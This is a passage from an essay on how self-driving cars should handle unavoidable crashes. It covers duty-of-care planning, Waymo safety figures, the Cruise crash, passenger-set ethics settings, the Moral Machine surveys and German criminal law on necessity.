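The contract sometimes allows a car to break a traffic rule, though the car may not speed merely because human drivers do. American courts recognise a defence of necessity for someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater and imminent harm when there is no reasonable alternative. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), an appeals court said that drivers commit no offence by straying from their lane if this is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a wandering cyclist. D'Amato and colleagues therefore let a car break a rule if a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, and breaking the rule would do less harm than obeying it and would breach no duty to anybody else.

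The planner surrounds the car with a "duty of care envelope", the smallest acceptable distance to another road user or object. The distance depends on such things as speed, the road surface, and whether the other party is a vehicle or a pedestrian. Whoever or whatever is about to collide with the car is the "imminent hazard". When the planner predicts a collision, it looks for a path in this order:

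1. It avoids the collision, keeps its distance from everyone and obeys traffic rules.
2. If that is impossible, it may come too close to the imminent hazard, but to nobody else.
3. If that fails too, it may also break a traffic rule, provided it can return to lawful driving or reach a safe state.
4. If it cannot avoid the collision, it brakes and steers as hard as it can to reduce the impact, still keeping its distance from everyone else.

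If a pedestrian steps in front of the car on a two-lane road and the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the double yellow line to go round the pedestrian. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes, even though it will hit the pedestrian. Gerdes says the car should try to resolve the conflict with the person who created it, "without bringing other people into it".

In the three-option case, the people crossing are the imminent hazard. The planner cannot choose B, because it may not bring the bystander into its envelope, or C, because steering into a barrier does not end in a safe state. The car therefore brakes in its lane.

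This procedure needs far less information than harm minimisation. D'Amato and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no system could distinguish individuals at the level of detail in the Moral Machine survey, or accurately predict the outcome of a collision several seconds ahead. Nyholm and Smids thought face recognition might estimate a pedestrian's age, but that any estimate of their health would be a guess. Better cameras will improve some of these estimates, but they cannot show how well a stranger's body will withstand an impact. This is a strong objection to ranking people by their characteristics, which most lawyers would prohibit anyway, but a weaker one to a rule that only counts people and estimates the speed at which the car would hit them.

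The drawback of this simplicity is that D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm, however slight. If a child runs into the road and the only way to miss the child is to scrape the side of a car in the next lane at low speed, the planner must hit the child. Few supporters of individual rights would go that far, since a child's life matters far more than a scraped door. An engineer could permit minor impacts with third parties, but would then have to estimate how severe each impact would be and decide how severe an impact a third party must accept.

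D'Amato and colleagues also claim support from Thomson's 1985 paper, because she says there that rights take priority over utility. But she also thought that the passer-by may turn the trolley onto the one man, and the car D'Amato and colleagues describe would not do the equivalent. Their position is closer to that of Hübner and White, who would keep uninvolved people out of a crash.

### Injury rates of driverless cars

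If careful driving prevents most crashes, a rule about victims will seldom matter. Waymo publishes the largest set of figures on this. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

| Crashes causing | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
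| serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| injury, involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas on the same types of road, excluding freeways. Waymo takes the human figures from police records and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the human injury-crash rate, because the police never hear about roughly a third of those crashes. The Waymo figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

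The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the table does not compare Waymo with a sober, attentive person. It does not adjust for the time of day, and none of these cities has much snow. Analysts have also noted that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). These limits could change the percentages, but they are unlikely to account for a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes.

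Deaths are harder to compare. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, cites an American average of 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024. At that rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over Waymo's entire distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

Waymo's record supports putting careful driving first, but it cannot show whether a rule about victims would reduce or increase deaths, because it measures each car's whole behaviour. There seems to be no documented crash in which an automated car demonstrably chose between people. World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) similarly observed that, among collisions in general, ones resembling the trolley problem never appear in the news or in court decisions. But crash reports would rarely reveal such a choice. The reports American regulators require give the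 worst injury in the crash but not the number of people injured, and an injury record cannot show which other paths the planner considered.

### The Cruise crash

The best-known injury involving a driverless car followed from an ordinary safety rule. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, for which the programmed response was to pull over and clear the road. The car therefore moved off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

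California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars later that month. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and told the federal safety regulator that the car should have stayed where it was. Streetsblog USA's *The False Trolley Problem at the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) notes that no Waymo has ever dragged a pedestrian down the street.

The crash counts somewhat against Twohig's claim, because the danger came from another driver. It otherwise supports the case for having no rule about victims. The software never compared the woman with anybody else, and a formula for doing so would not have helped her, because the car was not detecting her. A better rule for uncertain situations might have helped. D'Amato and colleagues had already proposed that, if perception fails when a collision is imminent, the planner should assume the hazard is still present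 even if its location is no longer known. A car that followed this principle would probably have stayed still.

The rule to pull over still distributed risk, even though it mentioned no victims. A car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind, so pulling over protects its passengers and the people in following vehicles. It also endangers anyone caught under the car. Engineers who refuse to think about who might be hurt, because they aren't choosing victims, are more likely to overlook people under the car.

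### Rare cases and false alarms

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (2020), Geoff Keeling defends the use of trolley cases against objections including the claim that they are irrelevant because they will not happen. Even an unrealistic case can help to identify a moral principle by holding everything else constant, and the principle may then apply to realistic cases. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* adds that anyone who dismisses the cases must identify a difference that prevents us from drawing conclusions from them. Uncertainty is the most plausible difference, but people still disagree about whether to endanger the bystander in the three-option case, which contains only probabilities.

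Such cases may also happen more often than engineers suggest. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites estimates that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a genuine dilemma arose once in 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 every year. At that rate, we would expect only 0.02 of them in Waymo's 271.3 million miles, so their absence from its record is almost no evidence that they are rarer than this.

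The same numbers are also a good argument for leaving the rule out. In the three-option case, swerving onto the pavement instead of braking saves 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 expected deaths. But if the car swerves because of a false alarm, when braking would have hurt nobody, it causes 0.40 expected deaths. The rule therefore saves lives only if there is less than one false alarm for every two genuine cases. If genuine cases occur once in 12 billion miles, false alarms must occur less than once in 24 billion miles, which is almost ninety times the distance Waymo has driven. No manufacturer could demonstrate that on the road before releasing the rule, and simulations would have to reproduce errors that nobody has yet noticed.

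A consequentialist should take this argument seriously, since it needs no premise about rights. But it depends on the figures, because the permitted number of false alarms rises if dilemmas are more common. The argument also applies only to manoeuvres that endanger someone who was safe, so it gives no reason against counting people when all of them are already in the car's path.

### Braking also settles who is hit

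Gerdes concedes that a car without an explicit rule for dilemmas "would nevertheless behave in some way", whether someone designed that behaviour or it emerged from other rules, and says it is therefore fair to ask manufacturers what their cars would do. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that a simple instruction such as "hitting the brakes" cannot avoid the ethical questions of distributing risk, even in regular traffic.

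A manufacturer can simulate the three-option case and see that its car brakes. If it then releases the software, it knows that the people crossing will bear the danger. Braking may still be the better policy, because it is predictable, tolerates sensor errors and does not redirect the danger to third parties. But these are reasons for preferring one distribution of harm to another, and the manufacturer needs such reasons as much as the designer of an explicit formula does.

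Developers who say they don't choose victims may still rank what their cars should avoid hitting. The law blog LexBlog says that cars will never choose whom to kill, because nobody knows before a crash whether it will be fatal. It also reports that Google's car gives top priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then fixed objects. In the three-option case, that order selects C, because A and B endanger pedestrians while C hits only a barrier. The ranking would therefore put the passenger in danger, even though it doesn't mention passengers.

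Hilgendorf's example of three children who run in front of a car is even harder for this position. A car that stays in its lane and brakes would hit all three, while one that steers to one side would hit only one. The duty-of-care rules allow the car to steer, because all the children are imminent hazards and no third party is involved, but they don't require it to choose one collision over three. An engineer who wants that result has to let the software count the children.

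## Who should choose the rule

A car that always brakes endangers particular people, just as a car with an explicit formula does, so somebody has to choose between the designs. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, name three groups who might decide: consumers who buy the cars, manufacturers who program them, and governments. The general public is a fourth candidate, because many of the people a car might hit will never buy one.

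### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) would leave the choice to the passenger. The car would have a dial with three settings. In altruistic mode it always sacrifices its passengers to save people outside, and in egoistic mode it does the reverse. In impartial mode it counts everyone equally and minimises deaths. The passenger could change the setting for each journey, for instance when a child is on board.

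The reasons for letting passengers choose the rule are partly legal. The law may excuse a driver who kills somebody to save their own life, but a programmer, who is not in danger, may have no such excuse. If the passenger makes the choice, the driver's excuse might still apply. Contissa and colleagues also expect people to accept automated cars more readily if they can choose a rule that matches their own moral convictions.

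A car rarely knows for certain who will die, so they then replace the three settings with a continuous scale. The passenger's life has a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and the life of anyone outside the car has a weight of 1 − *x*. For each path, the car multiplies the probability of each death by the weight of that life and adds up the results. It then takes the path with the lowest total. Suppose swerving has a 0.5 chance of killing the passenger, and driving on has a 0.7 chance of killing a pedestrian. At *x* = 0.5, the totals are 0.25 for swerving and 0.35 for driving on, so the car swerves. At *x* = 0.6, they are 0.30 and 0.28, so it drives on.

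If passengers could set how a car weighs their lives against other people's, one who valued their own life 99 times as much as a stranger's would have the car kill a pedestrian for certain rather than accept a 2 per cent risk of dying. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should tolerate this. They want legislation or case law to limit how selfish a setting passengers can choose, and they would hold the manufacturer liable for offering an illegal one. Insurers would probably charge more for selfish settings.

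The knob also excludes some moral views, because the passenger can choose only how much their own life counts. In the three-option case, braking scores 0.60(1 − *x*), the pavement scores 0.40(1 − *x*) and the barrier scores 0.50*x*. The car hits the barrier if *x* is below about 0.44 and otherwise swerves at the bystander. It never brakes in its lane, because braking is worse than swerving onto the pavement at every setting below *x* = 1, where the two tie. A passenger who agrees with Hilgendorf that a car must not redirect danger onto a bystander therefore has no setting that matches that view. Contissa and colleagues intend this. When the passenger is not at risk, they want the car to minimise deaths whatever the setting, because they think the difference between killing and letting die disappears once someone decides in advance.

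The knob also gives people outside the car no say. Bracanović objects in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* that nobody can presume a pedestrian's consent to being run over so that a passenger can live. This applies to the egoistic setting but not to the altruistic one, at least when the passenger is travelling alone. A parent who chooses the altruistic setting with children in the car accepts the risk on their behalf too. The proposal also suits private cars better than robotaxis, where a stranger would have to set the knob before a ten-minute ride.

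### The prisoner's dilemma of selfish settings

Gogoll and Müller think personal settings would leave everyone worse off. They compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides on Pan's paper, gives the example of three people in two cars, where each person is equally likely to be in either car. One car holds two people, the other holds one, and only one of the cars can escape. If both cars minimise harm, the person travelling alone dies. If both cars protect their own occupants, either car may be lost, so the expected number of deaths is 1.5. Each person's risk of death is therefore 1/3 under the harm-minimising setting and 1/2 under selfish settings.

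This explains why people would want everyone to cooperate, but not why anyone would refuse. For that we need the risks when the two cars have different settings. Suppose each car is equally likely to be the one that decides, and that the car carrying Johanna, the driver in Gogoll and Müller's example, follows her setting. Her risk of dying is then:

| Johanna's setting | Other car minimises harm | Other car protects its occupants |
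|---|---|---|
| Minimise harm | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Protect occupants | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Whatever the other car does, Johanna is safer with the selfish setting. The other driver can reason the same way, so both end up with a risk of 1/2 when they could have had 1/3. Gogoll and Müller expect even people who would prefer a moral setting to switch once they notice that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them. Their solution, which Bracanović quotes, is for the government to impose a single setting on all cars through an industry standard: "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

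The prediction that everyone turns selfish may be too pessimistic. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* reports experiments in which participants programmed a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Participants were more likely to save the pedestrians if other drivers did so too, but many still saved them when others were selfish. A government could also encourage cooperation without banning selfish settings. Sell (2023), in *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles*, favours a mandatory setting but mentions higher taxes or insurance premiums for cars with selfish settings as another option.

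A more serious problem is that the argument again relies on equal chances. Someone who always travels alone is always in the smaller group in Pan's example. That person dies in every such dilemma under the mandatory setting, but in half of them if all cars are selfish. Pedestrians don't appear in the example. They have good reason to want a limit on selfish cars, but any common rule would provide one, including a rule that protects people on the pavement. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore a better argument for having one rule than for making that rule harm-minimising.

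### The Mercedes statement

In 2016 a Mercedes representative said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety ahead of other people's, such as pedestrians'. Kirchmair objects that this policy puts a price on decisions about life and death. Daimler, then the parent company, soon denied having decided in favour of occupants. It said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives, and that choosing one person over another would be illegal in Germany. It added that its engineers would concentrate on avoiding such situations.

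Whatever the representative meant, manufacturers have an incentive to favour passengers. Contissa and colleagues point out that passengers decide which car to buy or rent, so if manufacturers choose the setting, market pressure will push them to put passengers first. A company that minimised total harm could lose customers to one that did not, which puts it in Johanna's position. Public anger can push manufacturers the other way, as the reaction to Mercedes showed, but the public may never hear about a preference hidden in a cost function.

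Only manufacturers know some of the relevant facts, such as how often their software mistakes a shadow for a person. That is a reason to make them disclose error rates to whoever writes the rule, but it does not give them authority over people who have never bought their cars.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys in 2015. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid each of them 25 cents.

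| Study | Participants | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger or kill ten pedestrians? | 76% would sacrifice the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | What if the sacrifice saves between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approve for one pedestrian, and approval rises with the number |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, imagining a relative on board? (1–100) | Median 19 for the harm-minimising car, 50 for the protective one |
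| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points between algorithms? | A car that kills its passenger to save ten gets a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? (0–100) | Average agreement below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car whose algorithm the government regulates? (likelihood) | Median 21 with regulation, 59 without |

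In the third study, participants rated the sacrifice as less moral when they imagined a relative in the car with them than when they imagined being alone, but still above the midpoint of the morality scale. They were also more willing to see the law require a sacrifice from an algorithm than from a human driver, but the requirement for algorithms still lacked majority support.

The last two studies are as much a problem for Gogoll and Müller as for Klampfer, because participants rejected a rule that would restrain everybody. They may have overlooked the benefit, since the scenarios made them picture their own car sacrificing them and drew less attention to the protection they would gain from everyone else's cars. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the answers reflect opinion at the very start of a new public issue and may not last. The deaths in the scenarios were also certain, so we can learn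 little from them about whether people would accept a slightly higher risk.

### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers helped develop a much larger survey, the Moral Machine. It was an online game, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which an automated car with failed brakes had to hit one of two groups. Each session had thirteen of these dilemmas. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 40 million decisions from millions of people in 233 countries and territories.

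*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), which puts the same test to language models, lists the nine factors that the game varied:

- staying on course or swerving
- pedestrians or passengers
- women or men
- fit or large people
- higher or lower social status
- people crossing lawfully or unlawfully
- the young or the elderly
- more people or fewer
- humans or pets

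The game chose the features of each scenario at random. As *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023) explains, this let the researchers estimate the effect of each feature without assuming any formula for how people weigh them. The effect is the probability of sparing characters with a feature minus the probability of sparing those with its opposite. For age it was 0.49 in favour of the young. In a forced choice between two groups, that means players spared the younger group about three times in four, since 0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49. The average would be the same whether three-quarters of players always chose the young or every player did so three-quarters of the time, though these are very different kinds of disagreement for a legislator.

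Players' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their preferences for sparing women and pedestrians were weak. According to an account published by the World Economic Forum (2018), 491,921 players gave demographic details, but their moral preferences did not differ markedly between demographic groups.

Geography mattered more. Awad and colleagues grouped countries into three clusters:

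| Cluster | Main countries | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | A stronger preference for staying on course |
| Eastern | East Asian and Islamic countries | A much weaker preference for the young |
| Southern | Latin America, France and countries with French influence | Stronger preferences for women, the young and the fit, and a weaker one for humans over pets |

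A worldwide rule based on the average would therefore go against the preferences of many people in at least one cluster, while separate rules could make an elderly pedestrian's risk depend on the country they are in.

The players were volunteers who found the game online. They were mostly male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties, so even 40 million decisions are not a representative sample. A game open to anybody also attracts people who click for fun. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) describes a follow-up that dealt with this by paying 2,086 participants and adding five dilemmas in which they could save everyone or kill everyone. The analysis excluded anybody who killed everyone more than once. This removes careless answers, but the participants again came from Mechanical Turk.

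### When people can ask for equal treatment

A more basic limitation of the Moral Machine game was that players had to choose one group or the other, so someone who thought age irrelevant could not say so. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) reports several studies that offered equal treatment as an option. Participants overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore gender, age and status. According to Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?*, Bigman and Gray think the apparent preference for inequality in the Moral Machine results may be a product of the game's format.

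The same person could want cars to ignore age and still pick the child when a game requires a choice. Or direct questions may encourage respectable answers, and forced choices may reveal what people really feel. But a legislator wants to know what policy people would accept, and Bigman and Gray's question is much closer to that. A private preference for saving children is no reason to write it into law if the same people, when asked, would rather leave it out.

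However, equal treatment does not settle the three-option case. A rule can ignore age, gender and status whether it counts lives, which favours B, or refuses to count them. This criticism therefore does not undermine the Moral Machine's finding that people prefer to save larger groups, though that finding comes from cases where the deaths are certain.

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies in which participants' moral decisions varied with the perspective they took and with whether they answered intuitively or after deliberation. If the same person favours the pedestrian when imagining a walk and the passenger when imagining a drive, researchers have to choose a perspective before they can report a preference. Krügel and Uhl surveyed Germans about everyday manoeuvres instead of fatal dilemmas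 and found participants willing to take on some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users. The conflict between approving of a rule and buying a car that follows it may therefore be milder when the stakes are smaller.

### Letting survey answers vote

Noothigattu and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, went beyond describing people's preferences and built a system that uses them to decide dilemmas automatically. From 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine players, the system infers how much weight each player gives to each feature, then combines these weights into a single model. A car facing a dilemma would use the model to score the alternatives and choose the one with the highest score.

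This is a big step from the game's original purpose, which *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), citing Awad, calls purely descriptive. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that preferences are facts about people, and that no way of combining them can by itself establish what a car ought to do. Some of those preferences may be prejudices. Defenders can answer that the system follows a moral principle, which is to maximise utility. They would then have to defend that principle. The players' choices would also be only evidence about utility, and poor evidence if the players were thinking of something else.

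Averaging also disadvantages minorities. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines a population of two groups, each with uniform preferences. When the groups disagree, the minority gets its way less often than its share of the population, and the shortfall grows as their views move further apart. If people exaggerate their preferences to influence the average, the majority wins every dispute whenever the process reaches a stable outcome. A group that loses a vote in ordinary politics may win the next or bargain for something in return, but it can do neither when the weights are fixed in a planner.

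### The case for the legislature

Kirchmair argues that the law must set the rule. Companies and private individuals may not make life-and-death decisions except in emergencies, such as when their own lives are at stake, and someone who sets a rule months ahead is not in an emergency. A parliament also represents bystanders, who can vote even though they are not customers. It debates in public, courts can review its laws, and a later parliament can repeal them.

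The obvious objection to letting the state choose the rule is that the state would be ordering deaths. Bracanović thinks it makes no moral difference whether a passenger or a government uses people merely as means. He imagines a time machine that freezes a crash so that a committee of experts can take its time deciding whom the car should hit. He argues that, however much time and expertise the committee has, it still treats the people affected merely as means if it never consults them. He also quotes the German Ethics Commission's warning that a state prescribing the "correct" ethical choice would act "in a very paternalistic manner". He concludes that cars should have no rule for choosing one life over another.

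A state that followed this advice would still be responsible for approving cars that always brake. But permitting a design that endangers the people already in the car's path is different from requiring every car to swerve at a bystander. People who accept the moral distinction between doing and allowing harm will think the requirement needs a much stronger justification.

A legislature can also limit the choices without dictating all of them. It might ban selfish settings and the use of personal characteristics, and protect people on the pavement, while leaving other details open. Manufacturers would then decide those details, and they would have the same reason as before to favour their passengers. A legislature therefore has to consider who will decide whatever it leaves open.

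Bracanović adds that a majority can be wrong, and that a referendum on abortion or capital punishment does not settle whether either is right. This is true, but parliaments still legislate on both. They claim the authority to decide without claiming to have found the moral truth. That leaves the question of what they owe to citizens who reject the result.

### What public preferences can contribute

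Surveys are most useful for predicting how people will respond to a rule. Feess and Muehlheusser (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, model the trade-off that Bonnefon and colleagues warned about, in which a harm-minimising rule discourages people from adopting safer cars. To weigh this trade-off, a regulator needs to know how many buyers a rule would deter, even if their reasons are selfish.

*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* used this reasoning in a survey of people in Britain and Japan. Most Japanese respondents wanted cars to give priority to pedestrians, while the British were divided. In both countries, fewer people said they would buy a car with any given mandatory setting than a car whose algorithm the question did not mention. The paper suggests that letting buyers choose the setting might therefore save the most lives, at least at first. But people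 willing to buy a car with an unmentioned algorithm might not want one with an adjustable setting. Respondents may have been put off by being reminded of fatal crashes, and an adjustable setting would remind them every time they got in. The purchases were also hypothetical, and people who ride in robotaxis may never ask about the algorithm.

Public views can also help choose among rules that are already acceptable on other grounds. A legislature might first exclude any rule that ranks people by age, gender or status, whatever the Moral Machine's players preferred, and then ask the public how much extra journey time they would accept to make streets safer for cyclists. Experts cannot settle that question, and the people who share the roads have to live with the result.

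A discussion is better than a game for such questions. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the government has to publish a statement of safety principles under the Act. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) reports research on how people understand that standard, which will inform the statement. Participants had time to learn about the subject, hear other views and discuss trade-offs before forming an opinion. The research concerns the overall standard of driving, not the choice of victims, but the same method could put the three-option case to a group that includes drivers, cyclists and people who mostly walk. They could explain why they want the car to brake or swerve, giving a legislature reasons to weigh that clicks in a game don't provide.

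## Whether deciding in advance makes a killing criminal

If a company programs its cars to take option B and a bystander dies, the car has done what its designers intended. A prosecutor would have to ask whether the engineers who wrote the rule, or the managers who approved it, committed a crime. No court seems to have decided such a case, so lawyers argue from older cases about people who acted in an emergency.

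### Kohler's driver and Welzel's railway official

In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who cannot stop in time and can only steer. People are straight ahead, to the left and to the right, and none of them can get away. Kohler thought the law should not punish the driver for killing A when B or C would have died if the car had gone straight on.

In Hans Welzel's 1951 case, a freight car breaks loose on a steep mountain line and runs towards a station where a passenger train is standing. A railway official changes the points at the last minute and sends the freight car into the only siding, where it kills three workers, as the official expected. According to Kirchmair, who quotes the case, Welzel wanted to show that the official is not culpable.

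Both cases concern one person's punishment after the event. Von Ungern-Sternberg writes that German law does not approve of the killing in such cases but makes allowance for a difficult personal decision. An engineer who programs option B may have a weaker claim to that allowance, being more like someone writing the railway's rule book than like the official at the points.

### Causing a death and intending it

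Under German criminal law, a court considers in three stages whether the act fits the legal definition of an offence, whether it was unlawful, and whether the accused was culpable. If the answer at any stage is no, the accused is acquitted.

Causation is easy to show for option B, because the bystander would have lived if the software had braked the car. It makes little difference that many people worked on the software. In 1990 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld convictions of managers who had kept a leather spray on sale after reports that it was making users ill. None of them could escape liability by arguing that the others would have outvoted him.

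Intention is a harder question. Manslaughter under section 212 of the German Criminal Code requires intention, but German law defines this broadly enough to include *dolus eventualis*, in which a person recognises that somebody may die and accepts this. A person who seriously trusts that nobody will die is at most negligent.

An engineer could say that the three-option case will probably never happen, and that the bystander has a 0.60 chance of surviving if it does. The first point is weak because the rule only matters if the case arises, and the engineer can hope it never does while still accepting the death if it does. The second is better, but a 0.40 risk of death is high, and people who deliberately impose such a risk often struggle to persuade a court that they trusted in a good outcome.

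Proof also depends on how the company wrote the rule. If its engineers simulated the bend, saw the car hit the bystander and released the software anyway, the records would show that they foresaw the death. If they chose a weight to make overtaking smoother and never thought about the bend, a prosecutor could hardly prove more than negligence. The law may therefore expose engineers who test their software carefully to a more serious charge than those who don't.

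If foreseeing and accepting a death is enough for intention, engineers who choose option A also act with intention. Any legal difference between A and B must come from the other requirements.

Under German law, an attempt begins when a person takes the immediate step towards committing the offence. If programming the car can be manslaughter, Mitsch (2018) asks in *Die Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, why isn't it attempted manslaughter as soon as the programmer writes the software? And if it isn't, at what point in the car's journey does the attempt begin? If installing the software were enough, a company could commit thousands of attempts before any of its cars faced a dilemma. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that the law of homicide fits badly with a rule that may be in a car for years before it is used.

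### Necessity under section 34

Necessity is a defence for doing harm to prevent a greater harm. In Germany, section 34 makes an act lawful if it is an appropriate means of averting a present danger that the person could not have averted otherwise, and if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it damages. Under this rule, Welzel's official could lawfully send the freight car into a herd of sheep.

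Most German criminal lawyers hold, however, that the official may not send it into three workers, because lives do not outweigh one another, whatever their number. They usually cite the Aviation Security Act judgment for this, although the court did not decide whether the pilot would be criminally liable. On this view, section 34 cannot justify option B, even if thirty people were crossing instead of three.

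Mitsch thinks this debate has concentrated too much on weighing interests and neglected the other requirements, which also cause trouble for a programmer:

| Requirement of section 34 | Difficulty for the programmer |
|---|---|
| A present danger | Nobody is in danger when the programmer works, and the program itself creates the danger to the people it steers towards |
| No other way to avert it | Companies and authorities could keep automated cars off the road |
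| An appropriate means | The law may not make an outsider put up with an injury even to save a life, as when doctors take blood by force |
| Awareness of the danger | The programmer imagines emergencies but does not perceive the real one |

Keeping the cars off the road would leave people exposed to the dangers of human driving, and Mitsch accepts that there are good legal reasons against a ban, though he wants lawyers to spell them out. The timing problem may have a solution. German lawyers generally accept that a protective device installed in advance can count as self-defence if it operates only once an attack is under way. A court could treat a crash program similarly and ask whether the danger exists when the car swerves. This would not help with option B, though, because the weighing of lives would still fail.

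Mitsch also asks whether a bystander would have a right of self-defence against the car, a test that he has not seen anyone else apply to these cars. Nobody has a right of self-defence against a lawful act, so if the swerve towards the pavement were lawful, a bystander who could escape only by forcing the car into the barrier would have no such right. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to classify the swerve as unlawful, even if they don't want to punish the engineer.

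### Facts that a car cannot recognise

Section 34 requires a judgement about the whole situation, and sensors cannot detect some of the relevant facts. Mitsch describes a car that can avoid an obstacle only by hitting a young mother on one side of the road or her four-year-old child on the other. The mother sees what is about to happen and signals for the car to hit her. A human driver could understand her signal. Mitsch argues that her consent would justify injuring her, and that consent and necessity together could justify killing her, but that hitting the child would be unlawful.

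In another of Mitsch's examples, a man on the left of the road points a loaded pistol at somebody on the right. The law permits the car to hit the man in defence of the other person if he is a robber, but not if he is a police officer making a lawful arrest. Mitsch doubts that software could distinguish the two cases.

The same difficulty divides lawyers over "defensive necessity", which permits more harm to a person who is the source of the danger than to an outsider. Armin Engländer, whom Mitsch quotes, argues that manufacturers must not program a car to save its user by killing another road user unless that person caused the danger. His argument assumes that the car can identify who caused the danger. Thomas Weigend replies that sensors will hardly be able to establish whether a man is in the road because he got drunk, his heart failed or he is a police officer on duty.

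Weigend's objection, like the example of the lost marathon runners, counts against putting fault into the formula at all. It is less relevant to option B, because we can see that the bystander on the pavement is not the source of the danger without knowing why the three people are crossing.

Mitsch's reasoning about consent may matter more for option C. A passenger who deliberately chose the altruistic setting of an ethical knob has agreed to bear the danger, much as the mother does. If consent and necessity together can justify killing the mother, they might also justify a car driving this passenger into the barrier. This reasoning would not cover a passenger who had never heard of the setting, because that passenger has not consented.

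### Conflicting duties

German law also recognises a conflict of duties. A father who can reach only one of his two drowning children does nothing unlawful by letting the other drown, because the law cannot require the impossible. But a duty not to kill normally prevails over a duty to save somebody, so Welzel's official acts unlawfully, even if he escapes punishment.

Weigend and others think a programmer's position is different. Every available program breaks a prohibition on killing, so the programmer, like Foot's tram driver, is choosing whom to kill rather than choosing between killing and failing to save. A person carried along by a panicking crowd is in a similar position if he must step on one of two people who have fallen in front of him. It would be absurd if he committed a crime whichever one he stepped on. If the programmer's duties conflict in the same way, the law must permit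 at least one program, and it may permit option B.

However, the programmer can refuse to write the software, whereas the person in the crowd cannot stop. The eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff held that prohibitions never conflict, and doing nothing does usually satisfy all of them. A defender can answer that refusing would lead to more deaths by keeping automated cars off the road, but that is not a reason to choose B over A.

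The Spanish criminal lawyer Ivó Coca-Vila would settle the choice by examining each person's legal position. He argues that people must generally bear their own misfortunes and may not pass them on to others who are not responsible, and that solidarity between strangers does not require anyone to give up their life. He concludes that a car may not redirect danger to a bystander, and he rejects programming cars to minimise social damage.

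Coca-Vila and Hilgendorf agree that B is impermissible but disagree about whether the law can ever require a car to choose the option that harms fewer people. Coca-Vila thinks that if several people are in an equal position, the law leaves the choice open regardless of the numbers, so a lifeguard who can rescue either two swimmers or one may choose the one, because that swimmer's claim is no weaker for being alone. Hilgendorf would require a car to hit one child instead of two or three if all of them are in the same danger.

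### Excuses for people in danger

An unlawful act goes unpunished if the person who committed it was not culpable. Section 35 of the German Criminal Code excuses someone who commits an unlawful act to avert a present danger to their own life, limb or liberty, or that of a relative or someone else close to them. It can excuse a driver who swerves onto the pavement to escape death. Section 35 does not cover a programmer in an office, who is not in danger and is a stranger to the people crossing the road.

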